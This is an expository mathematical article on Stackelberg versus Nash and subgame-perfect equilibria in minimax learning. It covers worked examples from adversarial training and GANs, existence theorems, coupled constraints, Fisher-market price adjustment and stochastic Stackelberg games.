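# Stackelberg and subgame-perfect equilibria in minimax learning

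## Background: games in which one player moves first

A minimax problem is an optimisation problem in which one party picks x to make f(x, y) small and another picks y to make it large. The usual notation, min over x of max over y of f(x, y), also fixes the order of play. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the second party picks y after x and can base the choice on x. Game theorists call the party who picks x the leader and the party who picks y the follower. When both play as well as they can, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

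The better-known Nash equilibrium applies when both players choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice. The two equilibria coincide for some functions f, but not for many of those that matter in machine learning. Sometimes a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when a Nash equilibrium doesn't.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) gives two standard examples. In adversarial training, x is a classifier, such as a neural network that labels images, and y is a set of small changes to those images, which an attacker chooses to make that classifier fail. Here f(x, y) is the classifier's error on the altered images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), x is a generator, a network that turns random numbers into artificial images, and y is a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell real images from artificial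 ones. Here f(x, y) measures how well the discriminator separates them. In both cases x comes first and y adapts to it. The players are blocks of numbers that a computer program adjusts, and "leader" and "follower" refer to the order in which they are set.

### Payoffs, best responses and two kinds of equilibrium

An action is one concrete choice: a single x from the set X of options open to the leader, or a single y from the follower's set Y. The payoff function f attaches a number to every pair of actions. The follower gains f(x, y) and the leader loses the same amount, so gains and losses sum to zero, and the game is a zero-sum game. (Conventions vary. In a recent textbook, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, have the leader maximise and the follower minimise, which flips the signs and leaves the ideas alone.)

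Suppose a developer can release one of three image classifiers, A, B or C, and an attacker who sees which one was released can distort the input images with either blur or noise. Each entry below is the number of wrong labels per 100 images.

| Leader's action | Blur | Noise | Worst case φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 60 |

A best response to x is an action y that maximises f(x, y). The best response to A and to C is noise, and the best response to B is blur. The last column lists the worst-case function, φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y), which is the number of errors the leader faces after each choice. The leader releases B because it has the smallest entry in that column. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair (x\*, y\*) in which x\* minimises φ and y\* is a best response to x\*. Here it is (B, blur), with 30 errors. Jin and colleagues call such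 a pair a global minimax point, and one always exists when f is continuous and both sets of actions are closed and bounded.

A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair from which neither player gains by changing alone while the other stays put. The two definitions look almost the same when written as inequalities that must hold for every x and y:

Nash: f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*)

Stackelberg: f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′)

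In both definitions, the left inequality means that the follower has no better reply to x\* than y\*. The right inequality differs: in the Nash definition, y\* stays fixed when the leader switches to another x, while in the Stackelberg definition, the follower answers each x with the reply that is worst for the leader. Since f(x, y\*) never exceeds the maximum of f(x, y′) over y′, every Nash equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium.

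The reverse fails in the table. At (B, blur), the developer would do better by switching to A, which makes only 10 errors under blur, so the pair is not a Nash equilibrium. But when the developer moves first, the attacker sees the switch and responds with noise, and A then makes 40 errors. In each of the other five cells, at least one player would also do better by switching. The game therefore has a Stackelberg equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium in single actions.

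When the two players' payoffs do not sum to zero, the follower may be indifferent between two replies that are very different for the leader, so the game needs a rule for which reply the leader assumes. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give each player a separate cost function and have the leader assume the worst of the follower's equally good replies. A zero-sum game does not need this rule, because every best response to x gives the leader the same cost, φ(x).

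### Strategies, subgames and working backwards

A strategy specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. The leader moves once, without observing anything first, so a leader's strategy is a single action. The follower's strategy is a function s that assigns a reply s(x) to every possible leader action x. In the table, the attacker has two actions but eight strategies, since there are two possible replies to each of three releases.

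The function is needed because the leader's decision depends on replies that never happen. The developer rejects A because the attacker would have replied with noise. An observer sees the attacker choose only "blur", which doesn't show how the attacker would have replied to A, and without that information nobody can say whether releasing B was sensible. When x is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, no one can write down the whole function, so a training program computes replies only for the values of x that it visits.

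A subgame is a part of a game that is itself a game. It starts at a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far, and it includes everything that can follow. The example has four subgames: the whole game and one for each classifier the developer might release. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect when it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The Nash condition here compares whole strategies, not single actions.

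Backward induction finds such a pair by solving the last move first. After A, the attacker gets 10 from blur and 40 from noise, so it picks noise. After B, blur gives 30 and noise 20, so it picks blur. After C, blur gives 50 and noise 60, so it picks noise. Replacing each of these subgames with its result leaves the developer to choose among 40, 30 and 60, and it picks B because 30 is the lowest. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore "release B" together with "noise after A, blur after B, noise after C".

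If the attacker's plan changes only to prescribe blur after C, the developer still prefers B, since 30 errors is fewer than 50. The attacker loses nothing, because the developer never chooses C. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. It isn't subgame perfect, because if the developer did choose C, blur would produce 10 fewer errors than the attacker's best response.

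Subgame perfection matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum, where it rules out empty threats. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of a chain of shops that threatens a price war against any newcomer. If the newcomer believes the threat and stays out, neither firm has a reason to change its strategy, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. But once the newcomer has entered, a price war would cost the chain more than it is worth. The newcomer foresees this and enters, and the chain accepts the competition.

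In a zero-sum game no threat is empty in this way, because whatever hurts the leader benefits the follower. Every Nash equilibrium of the sequential game therefore leads to a Stackelberg pair. To see this, suppose the leader plays x\*, the follower has plan s, and neither gains by changing alone. The reply s(x\*) must be a best response to x\*, or the follower would change it, so the leader's loss is φ(x\*). Any other x would give the leader a loss of f(x, s(x)), which is at most φ(x). Since the leader can't gain by switching, φ(x\*) ≤ f(x, s(x)) ≤ φ(x) for every x, and so x\* minimises φ. Subgame perfection only adds the requirement that the follower's plan also give best responses to moves the leader doesn't make. The distinction between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria still matters for machine learning because, as Fiez and colleagues point out, people who train GANs often add terms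 to only one network's objective, and the game is then no longer zero-sum.

### Moving second never hurts

If the attacker moves first in the example, min-max becomes max-min. The attacker announces a distortion, and the developer then picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on it. If the attacker announces blur, the developer releases A, which makes 10 errors. If the attacker announces noise, the developer releases B, which makes 20. The attacker wants more errors, so it announces noise, and max-min is 20. Min-max was 30, so each player does better by going second.

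Going second can never be a disadvantage in a zero-sum game. For any x and any y,

min over x′ of f(x′, y) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′).

The left-hand side involves only y and the right-hand side only x, and the inequality between them holds for every combination of the two. It therefore holds for the y that makes the left side largest and the x that makes the right side smallest, which gives

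max over y of min over x of f(x, y) ≤ min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

The difference between the two sides is the minimax gap, which is 10 errors in the example. The proof assumes that every x can be paired with every y. If the leader's choice changes the follower's options, the middle term may contain a pair that the rules forbid, in which case the proof fails.

The gap between min-max and max-min can be as large as the function's whole range. An example is f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where x and y are any real numbers. Whatever x the leader picks, the follower answers with y = π/2 − x, which makes the sine 1, its largest value. So φ(x) = 1 for every x, and min-max is 1. If the follower has to go first, the leader answers with x = −π/2 − y, which makes the sine −1, its smallest value, so max-min is −1.

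The same function has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which each player chooses a single action. At such an equilibrium (x\*, y\*), the value would have to be 1, because y\* is a best reply to x\*, and also −1, because x\* is a best reply to y\*. The follower wins by using the rule "play π/2 − x". No fixed y can replace this rule, because for any fixed y some x makes the sine equal to −1.

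Jin and colleagues prove the stronger result that the function has no Nash equilibrium even if each player considers only tiny changes. Their proof uses the gradient of f, which is the list of its first derivatives, one per variable, and points in the direction in which f rises fastest. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. The proof also uses the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives, which describes how f curves in each direction. For sin(x + y), both entries of the gradient are cos(x + y), so the stationary points lie where x + y is π/2 plus a whole multiple of π. All four entries of the Hessian are −sin(x + y), which at those points is either 1 everywhere or −1 everywhere. Even a local Nash equilibrium must be a stationary point where the leader is at a minimum in x and the follower is at a maximum in y, so f cannot curve downwards in x or upwards in y. At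 every stationary point of sin(x + y), the curvatures in x and y are equal and nonzero, so no point qualifies.

### When the order makes no difference

For one large family of functions the gap is zero. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and compact, in ordinary finite-dimensional space, if it is closed and bounded. A function is convex if it is shaped like a bowl, so that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and concave if it is shaped like a dome. If X and Y are convex and compact, and f is continuous, convex in x and concave in y, then

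min over x of max over y of f(x, y) = max over y of min over x of f(x, y),

and a Nash equilibrium exists.

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, describes it as a result about bilinear functions (linear in each variable with the other fixed) on simplices, which generalize the triangle to higher dimensions. Sion thinks that M. Shiffman was the first to treat the convex-concave case, in a 1949 report. Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, credit von Neumann with a more general theorem that already covered continuous functions satisfying quasi-convexity, a weaker condition than convexity. A function f is quasi-convex if, for every number c, the points where f is at most c form a convex set, and quasi-concave if −f is quasi-convex.

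Sion's theorem is the one most later authors cite. It requires only that f be quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y, and it replaces continuity with semicontinuity, a one-sided version, in each variable. Sion shows that the semicontinuity condition can't be dropped. Suppose both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and let f be 0 if x = 0 and y is below 1/2, or if x = 1 and y is at least 1/2; otherwise f is 1. This f is quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y. The player minimizing over x can always reach 0 by moving second and choosing x = 0 or x = 1, but if that player moves first, the other can always choose a y that makes f equal to 1.

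A Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a saddle point even when the two values are equal, although Buchanan and colleagues say it always is. The function f(x, y) = xy, with both variables between −1 and 1, is a counterexample. Here φ(x) is the absolute value of x, the leader plays 0, and both orders of play give the value 0. Every y is a best response to x = 0, so (0, 1) is a Stackelberg equilibrium. But if y stayed at 1, the leader would gain by switching to x = −1, so (0, 1) is not a saddle point. The only saddle point is (0, 0). Under the conditions of the theorem, the claim is correct when the follower has only one best response to x\*, and in general it is correct about the leader's half of the pair.

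The theorem doesn't cover most modern problems because they involve neural networks. The error of a deep network is not a convex function of the network's parameters, and it is rarely a concave function of the changes to an image. Jin and colleagues conclude that the order of play is crucial for such problems, and Buchanan and colleagues note that the equality usually fails in the cases their book covers. The two values can still be equal when the theorem's conditions fail. If f is a function of x alone plus a function of y alone, each player can ignore the other, so the order doesn't matter, whatever the shapes of the two functions. The two values are also equal for any continuous f on compact sets if the players may randomise over their actions.

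### How the ideas reached machine learning

Von Stackelberg published the leader-follower model in a 1934 German book on competition between firms, later translated as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). One firm commits to a quantity, and a rival sees it and adjusts. Profits do not sum to zero in such a market, and moving first can increase a firm's profit. In the textbook version with linear demand and no costs, the leader earns 1/8, compared with 1/9 if both firms choose simultaneously. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald gave decision theory its maximin model, which ranks decisions by their worst outcome and treats nature as a hostile follower. Reinhard Selten defined subgame perfection in a 1965 paper on oligopoly, a concept that the economist Eric Maskin has said von Stackelberg's model anticipated by many years. Control theorists also studied leader-follower games, including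 M. Simaan and J. B. Cruz in 1973. Machine-learning researchers mostly used the Nash equilibrium, and in 2019 two groups independently objected. Jin and colleagues, whose paper first appeared that February, argued that GANs and adversarial training are sequential games in their standard formulations and that a Nash equilibrium does not reflect who moves first. In June, Fiez and colleagues wrote that work on learning in games had been "narrowly focused on simultaneous play games and the Nash equilibrium solution concept". The sequential view has since become ordinary. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), a paper on aligning language models, sets up a zero-sum game whose follower sees the leader's action before moving, and uses the Stackelberg equilibrium as its solution without arguing for that choice.

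Every Nash equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, so a researcher who looked for a Nash equilibrium and found one had a valid answer to the sequential problem as well. The 2019 objection therefore matters only when no Nash equilibrium exists or when a good solution fails the Nash test. In experiments by Fiez and colleagues, ordinary gradient training of GANs sometimes settled at points that passed a local version of the Stackelberg test but failed the Nash test, and the generator and discriminator both performed well there.

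A more recent paper, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), treats adversarial training as a Stackelberg game if the program trains the adversary to convergence before each update of the main model, and as a simultaneous game if it updates both at the same rate. Garrido-Merchán also states that the order of play is immaterial in zero-sum games, which holds when players can randomise but fails when they must choose single actions, as sin(x + y) shows. The point about training is a useful warning, because code that gives both networks equal steps has no obvious leader. But it does not separate the problem from the method for solving it. An attacker who studies a released classifier moves second, whatever schedule the developer used to train it, and the GAN experiments of Fiez and colleagues show that training both networks equally can still lead to a Stackelberg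 point.

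## When the equilibrium exists

The game with three classifiers has a Stackelberg equilibrium because a finite list of numbers always has a largest and a smallest entry. With infinitely many actions, the follower may have no best response to some x, or the worst-case function φ may have no minimum. Neither can happen if the action sets are compact and f is lower semicontinuous in x and upper semicontinuous in the follower's action.

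Two definitions make "the wrong direction" precise. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at each point is at least as high as any limit of its values at nearby points, so it may jump up at a single point but not down. It is lower semicontinuous if its value at each point is no higher than any such limit. A continuous function satisfies both definitions.

A Stackelberg equilibrium exists if X and Y are non-empty and compact, and f is upper semicontinuous in y for every fixed x and lower semicontinuous in x for every fixed y.

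1. Every x has a best response. Take replies y₁, y₂, … whose payoffs f(x, yₙ) approach the supremum, the smallest number that f(x, y) never exceeds. Since Y is compact, some of these replies converge to a point y in Y. By upper semicontinuity, f(x, y) is at least the supremum, so y is a best response.
2. φ is lower semicontinuous. Let xₙ converge to x, and let y be a best response to x. The follower could also answer xₙ with y, so φ(xₙ) ≥ f(xₙ, y). By lower semicontinuity in x, the right-hand side cannot settle below f(x, y), which equals φ(x). So φ(xₙ) cannot settle below φ(x) either.
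3. φ has a minimum. This is the argument of step 1 again, applied to −φ on the compact set X.

Jin and colleagues state the result for continuous f. The weaker conditions allow f to jump, but exclude jumps that can prevent an equilibrium from existing. Suppose both players choose numbers from 0 to 1. The follower has no best response if f(x, y) equals y for y below 1 but equals 0 at y = 1. The leader has no best move if f(x, y) equals x for x above 0 but equals 1 at x = 0. Local versions of the equilibrium can fail to exist even when f is continuous and the sets are compact.

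The same proof gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because picking one best response for each x makes a complete plan for the follower. The plan may jump even when f is smooth. In the earlier example f(x, y) = xy on [−1, 1], the follower answers every positive x with 1 and every negative x with −1, and φ has a corner at the leader's best move. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) lists such corners among the reasons global solutions are hard to compute.

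A subgame-perfect equilibrium can exist even when the payoff is discontinuous. Apt and Simon prove in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) that one exists whenever every play of the game ends and only finitely many outcomes are possible. For example, a classifier can make only 0 to 100 mistakes on a fixed set of 100 images. The mistake count jumps as the classifier's parameters change, but both players are choosing among at most 101 values, so a largest and a smallest always exist.

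To prove that a Nash equilibrium exists, *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) has to add convexity and concavity to the same two semicontinuity conditions. Neural networks lack these added properties, and some GANs have no Nash equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues restate a known theorem that explains the difference: a pair is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Stackelberg equilibrium for both orders of play. On compact sets with continuous f, each order has an equilibrium, but the two orders may have none in common. Their example is f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy. They let x and y be any real numbers, but the result is the same with x in [−2, 2] and y in [−1, 1]. If x moves first, φ(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + |x|, whose minimum is 0, at x = 0. If y moves first, the best choice is y = 0, because for any other y the minimising player can make xy negative.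 The reply is then x = 1 or x = −1, and the payoff is −1/4. Every equilibrium has x = 0 when x moves first and x = ±1 when y moves first, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

### Unbounded action sets

The weights of a neural network can usually be any real numbers, so the players' strategy sets in machine learning are often not compact. An equilibrium may still exist, as it does for sin(x + y) on the whole plane, but it isn't guaranteed to.

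The function f(x, y) = xy, for real x and y, is a borderline case. When x = 0, the payoff is 0 whatever the follower does, but for any other x the follower can make xy as large as it likes, so it has no best reply. Zhang and colleagues handle this by allowing φ(x) to equal +∞. The leader's only sensible choice is then x = 0, and (0, y) satisfies both Stackelberg inequalities for every real y.

The game still has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the follower's plan would have to include a best response to every x, and x = 1, for example, has none. It does have a Nash equilibrium in strategies, in which the leader plays 0 and the follower adopts the plan s(x) = x. If the leader switches to another x, the payoff becomes x², which is worse for the leader than 0. The follower can't gain by deviating either, since the payoff is 0 for every reply to x = 0. So even in a zero-sum game, whether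 an equilibrium exists can depend on whether subgame perfection is required. Zhang and colleagues' definition is enough for someone who only wants the leader's choice, but someone who needs a follower that responds optimally to every x has to bound y.

An unbounded set for the leader is less of a problem if φ becomes large enough far from the origin. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2018), in *An example showing that A-lower semi-continuity is essential for minimax continuity theorems*, call a function inf-compact if, for every number c, the points where the function is at most c form a compact set. If φ is inf-compact and finite somewhere, it has a minimum, because the search can ignore everything outside a bounded region. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the leader's weights, as many training programs already do, makes φ inf-compact if X is closed and the original φ is lower semicontinuous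 and bounded below.

### Threats and ties

In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium of the sequential game leads to a Stackelberg pair, so empty threats change nothing on the path of play. It is possible to say exactly how much freedom they leave off the path. An action x\* and a plan s form a Nash equilibrium if and only if s(x\*) is a best response to x\* and

f(x, s(x)) ≥ φ(x\*) for every x.

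The inequality means that the leader cannot gain by switching. Subgame perfection also requires f(x, s(x)) = φ(x) for every x. In the classifier game, the attacker must plan to answer A with noise, because blur would tempt the developer to switch, but either reply to C works. Two of the attacker's eight plans therefore support a Nash equilibrium, and one of them is subgame perfect.

This slack makes computation easier, because a program searching for x\* needs only approximate replies to poor choices of x, as long as they are accurate enough to show that those choices are worse than x\*.

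*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) presents the underlying result for strictly competitive games, in which the two players always rank outcomes in opposite orders, whether or not the payoffs sum to zero. In any Nash equilibrium of such a game, each player uses a security strategy, meaning one with the best possible worst-case payoff. All the equilibria therefore give the same payoffs. Ties don't change this, because whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, so is the other.

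Both conclusions fail in general-sum games, where payoffs need not be opposed. Apt and Simon use the ultimatum game as an example. The leader demands a share x of a good worth 100, where x can be any number from 0 to 100. The follower either accepts, which gives the leader a payoff of x and the follower 100 − x, or rejects, which gives both a payoff of 0.

If the follower plans to accept a demand of 60 and reject anything higher, the leader can do no better than to demand 60. The same holds for any other number, so threats can support every possible division as a Nash equilibrium. But a threat to reject a demand below 100 is not credible, because the follower would be turning down a positive amount.

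Subgame perfection requires the follower to accept every demand below 100. At 100, the follower gets nothing either way. If the follower accepts, the leader demands 100 and the game has an equilibrium. If the follower rejects, there is no equilibrium, because the leader can always raise a demand below 100 slightly and still have it accepted. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore has the follower break the tie in the leader's favour. In the version with whole numbers, which Apt and Simon use in the tutorial, an equilibrium exists either way, and the leader gets 100 if the follower would accept that demand and 99 if not.

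A definition of Stackelberg equilibrium for general-sum games has to specify how the follower breaks ties. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) notes two competing versions in the literature, a strong equilibrium in which ties go in the leader's favour and a weak one in which they go against the leader. The strong equilibrium exists more often. Suppose payoffs are continuous, the action sets are compact, and the leader's moves x₁, x₂, … converge to x. The follower's best replies to those moves then have a limit point that is a best reply to x. With favourable ties, the leader gets at least as much at x as in the limit, so the leader's payoff can jump up at x but not down, and it therefore has a maximum. With unfavourable ties, the payoff can jump down, as it does at 100 in the ultimatum game, and a maximum may not exist.

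With more than two moves, a tie late in the game can affect several earlier players whose interests conflict, so that no way of breaking it favours them all. Economists nevertheless proved general existence theorems in the 1980s. *Existence and Characterization of Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information* (Harris, 1985) proves existence when payoffs are continuous, the set of possible histories is compact, and the way available actions depend on earlier play is restricted. The proof constructs the set of all equilibrium paths, so it also describes what can happen in equilibrium. *On the existence of subgame-perfect equilibrium in infinite-action games of perfect information* (Hellwig and Leininger, 1987) covers finitely or countably many players under similar conditions. *Equilibrium Existence for Large Perfect Information Games*, a later paper by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, proves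 a theorem that also allows infinitely many actions and an infinite horizon. Its proof does not depend on the length of the game.

These results can fail when nature makes random moves. *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) cites a four-stage game by Harris, Reny and Robson that has such moves and no subgame-perfect equilibrium in single actions. The paper also proves that two-player zero-sum games have such an equilibrium with or without random moves by nature.

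### When the leader's choice restricts the follower

Step 2 of the existence proof assumed that the follower could answer xₙ with the same y that was best against x. That may be impossible under coupled constraints, where the leader's choice x determines the set Z(x) of permitted replies, usually through a condition such as g(x, y) ≥ 0. In that case, φ(x) is the largest value of f(x, y) over y in Z(x). Such problems arise in robust optimisation when a design decision changes which failures can occur.

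Goktas and Greenwald show with a small example how much this changes. Let x and y lie in [−1, 1], let the rule be x + y ≤ 0, and let

f(x, y) = x² + y + 1.

The follower chooses the largest y allowed, which is −x. So φ(x) = x² − x + 1, which is smallest at x = 1/2. The follower replies with y = −1/2, and the leader's loss is 3/4.

If the maximising player moves first and chooses a positive y, the minimising player must choose x ≤ −y and picks x = −y, the permitted value closest to 0. The payoff is then y² + y + 1, which reaches 3 at y = 1. If y is zero or negative, x = 0 is available and the payoff is at most 1. So max-min is 3 and min-max is 3/4, the reverse of the usual inequality. The usual proof fails because it relies on the payoff at (1/2, 1), which is a forbidden pair. Each player prefers to move first here, because the first choice restricts the opponent's options.

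With coupled constraints, Stackelberg and Nash equilibria also need not coincide. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, the standard simultaneous-move concept for such constraints, neither player gains by switching alone to another permitted action. In the example, the follower's condition is y = −x, and the leader's is that x be as close to 0 as the rule allows. Both hold at every pair (x, −x) with x between −1 and 0, where the leader's loss ranges from 1 to 3. The Stackelberg equilibrium (1/2, −1/2) is not among these pairs, since a leader who took y = −1/2 as given would move to 0. Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2024), in *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, point out that the leader's loss is never lower at a generalized Nash equilibrium than at a Stackelberg equilibrium. At any generalized Nash equilibrium the follower is giving a best response, so the leader's loss is φ(x),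 which cannot be below the minimum of φ.

Coupled constraints can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose the leader chooses x in [0, 1] to minimize f(x, y) = x + y, and the follower then chooses y in [0, 1] to maximize it, subject to xy ≤ 0. If x = 0, the follower can choose any y and picks 1, so f = 1. If x is positive, the follower must choose y = 0, so f = x. The leader therefore wants the smallest positive x, which doesn't exist. The game has no equilibrium because the follower's options expand suddenly from {0} to [0, 1] when x reaches 0, even though f is continuous, both sets are compact, and the follower has a best response to every x.

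Lower semicontinuity of the options (also called lower hemicontinuity) rules this out. It requires that whenever xₙ converges to x and y is a permitted reply to x, some permitted replies yₙ to xₙ converge to y. In the example, y = 1 is a permitted reply to x = 0, but y = 0 is the only permitted reply to any positive x, so no permitted replies converge to 1 as positive xₙ converge to 0. Harris's theorem includes the same requirement.

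With this condition, step 2 of the proof works again. The follower answers xₙ with a nearby yₙ instead of y itself, so φ(xₙ) ≥ f(xₙ, yₙ). If f is lower semicontinuous in both variables jointly, the limit inferior of f(xₙ, yₙ) is at least f(x, y) = φ(x). Feinberg and colleagues state that φ is lower semicontinuous under these two assumptions. If X is also compact and every x has a best response, the leader has a best move.

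Only a sudden gain in the follower's options at the limit can leave the leader without an optimal choice in this way. If we reverse the example, so that the follower has only y = 0 when x = 0 and the whole interval [0, 1] otherwise, then φ(0) = 0 and φ(x) = x + 1 for positive x, and the leader's optimal choice is 0. Berge's maximum theorem, the usual tool, assumes that the options change continuously, without sudden gains or losses. Its conclusion, that φ is continuous, is stronger than the leader needs for an optimal choice to exist.

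Goktas and Greenwald's existence theorem assumes that X and Y are non-empty and compact, that Y is convex, that f and g are continuous, that every x leaves the follower at least one permitted reply, and that g is quasi-concave in x and y together. Quasi-concavity makes the set of permitted pairs convex. The rule xy ≤ 0 does not meet this condition because its permitted pairs form an L, which is not convex. Unlike earlier existence results, the theorem does not require the follower's best response to be unique.

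Joint quasi-concavity is not quite enough, because the follower's options can still jump at the edge of X. Let the leader choose a point x in a round disc, let p be one point on the rim, and let the follower choose a height y between 0 and 1. The permitted pairs form a slanted cone whose base is the disc and whose tip is at height 1 directly above p. The cone is convex, and setting g to minus the distance from the cone satisfies every assumption. Above p the follower may choose any height, but above every other point of the rim only height 0 is permitted. Let f be the distance from x to p plus the height y. As the leader moves along the rim towards p, the cost falls towards 0, but at p itself it is 1. The cost therefore never reaches 0, and the leader has no best choice.

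Adding Slater's condition, a standard assumption in optimisation, makes the theorem true if g is also concave in y. The condition requires that for each x some reply ŷ satisfy the constraints strictly, so that g(x, ŷ) > 0. Moving any permitted reply y slightly towards ŷ then gives a reply that also satisfies them strictly, and so remains permitted when x changes a little. The set of permitted replies is therefore lower semicontinuous in x. Slater's condition is not necessary for this. In the game with x + y ≤ 0, it fails at x = 1, where the only permitted reply is −1, but the set of permitted replies still changes continuously with x.

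### Gradient steps under coupled constraints

When the follower's options do not depend on x, Danskin's theorem lets the leader find the slope of φ by computing the best response, holding it fixed, and taking the gradient of f in x. Under coupled constraints, this method gives the wrong slope. In the game with f = x² + y + 1, the slope of φ is 2x − 1, but the slope of f in x is 2x. The method omits the −1, which is the leader's benefit from lowering the cap on y.

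A leader who takes small steps along 2x ends up at x = 0 and has a loss of 1 instead of 3/4. Goktas and Greenwald illustrate the error with a step size of 1, for which neither rule converges. Steps along the slope of f alternate between x and −x and average 0. Steps along the slope of φ, starting from 1/8, alternate between 1/8 and 7/8 and average 1/2, which is the correct answer.

The correct gradient, where φ has one, is

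∇φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y\*) + λ₁∇ₓg₁(x, y\*) + … + λ_d∇ₓg_d(x, y\*),

where y\* is a best response and g₁, …, g_d are the constraints. Each multiplier λ is the rate at which the follower's best payoff would rise if the corresponding constraint became looser. In the example g = −x − y and λ = 1, so the extra term is the missing −1. Economists call formulas of this kind envelope theorems. Goktas and Greenwald extend this one to convex functions φ with corners.

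Their method nests one loop inside another. For the current x, the inner loop moves y uphill on f, within the permitted set, until it is close to a best response. The method then computes the multipliers and takes one step down the corrected gradient in x. It gets within ε of an equilibrium in at most order 1/ε³ iterations, so halving the error can take eight times as many. The bound improves to roughly 1/ε² if f is strongly concave in y (that is, it curves downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola), and to roughly 1/ε if φ is also strongly convex. A simpler variant, which assumes a subroutine that returns exact best responses, needs at most order 1/ε² iterations even without strong convexity or concavity.

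All these rates assume that φ is convex, but φ can fail to be convex even when f and the constraints are linear. For example, if f(x, y) = y with the constraints y ≤ x and y ≤ −x, then φ(x) = −|x| on [−1, 1], which has separate minima at the two ends. In higher dimensions the number of such corner minima can grow very quickly, and the problem becomes NP-hard even when f is convex-concave and the constraints are linear. φ can also be convex when f is not convex in x. Goktas and Greenwald give the example f(x, y) = x³y − x²y²/2, where the best reply is y = x and φ(x) = x⁴/2 is convex. One sufficient condition for φ to be convex is that f is jointly convex in x and y and the permitted sets satisfy a matching concavity condition.

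Goktas and Greenwald's main application is the Fisher market, a model in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of divisible goods. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices at which the buyers' favourite affordable bundles add up to the supply. In the game, the leader sets the prices and the follower chooses every buyer's bundle. The constraints are coupled because prices determine what each buyer can afford. The payoff is the total price of the supply plus, for each buyer, the budget times the logarithm of the buyer's utility.

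A market with one unit of a single good shows why this works. Suppose two buyers have budgets of 30 and 70 and value the good by the amount they get. For a price p and amounts x₁ and x₂,

f = p + 30 log x₁ + 70 log x₂, with p·x₁ ≤ 30 and p·x₂ ≤ 70.

Both buyers spend everything, so x₁ = 30/p and x₂ = 70/p, and φ(p) equals p − 100 log p plus a constant. Its slope is 1 − 100/p, which is zero at p = 100. At that price the buyers take 0.3 and 0.7 of the good, and the market clears.

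The slope 1 − 100/p also equals supply minus demand, so gradient descent raises the price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. Economists call this adjustment process tâtonnement and have studied it since Léon Walras. Without the multiplier terms, the leader's slope would be 1 at every price, and the leader would keep cutting the price towards zero.

In Goktas and Greenwald's experiments, the process converged for three standard kinds of utility. It converged faster than the theory predicts for Cobb-Douglas buyers, who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, and more slowly for Leontief buyers, who want goods in fixed proportions and whose utilities have corners that the theory does not cover. Economists could already solve many of these markets in polynomial time by other methods, so the experiments mainly test the algorithm and do less to expand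 the set of markets that can be solved, but the game helps explain why simple price adjustment should work.

### Repeated leader-follower play

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, uses a set of states to model decisions made in sequence, where the result of one round affects the next. In *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022), the leader chooses x in the current state s, and the follower replies with a permitted y. The follower gains r(s, x, y) and the leader loses the same amount. The game then ends with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise, it moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s, x and y.

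A recursive Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair of policies, one action per state for each player, that forms a Stackelberg equilibrium in every state, including states that play never reaches. Its value function v satisfies

v(s) = min over x of max over y in Z(s, x) of [r(s, x, y) + γ·E v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E denotes the average over where the game may go. Value iteration starts from any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the bracketed payoffs differ by at most γd, and so do their min-max values. Each round therefore shrinks the error by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9 and payoffs between −1 and 1, starting from zero, 70 rounds bring the error below 0.01. Each round requires solving a minimax problem in every state, which may itself be hard.

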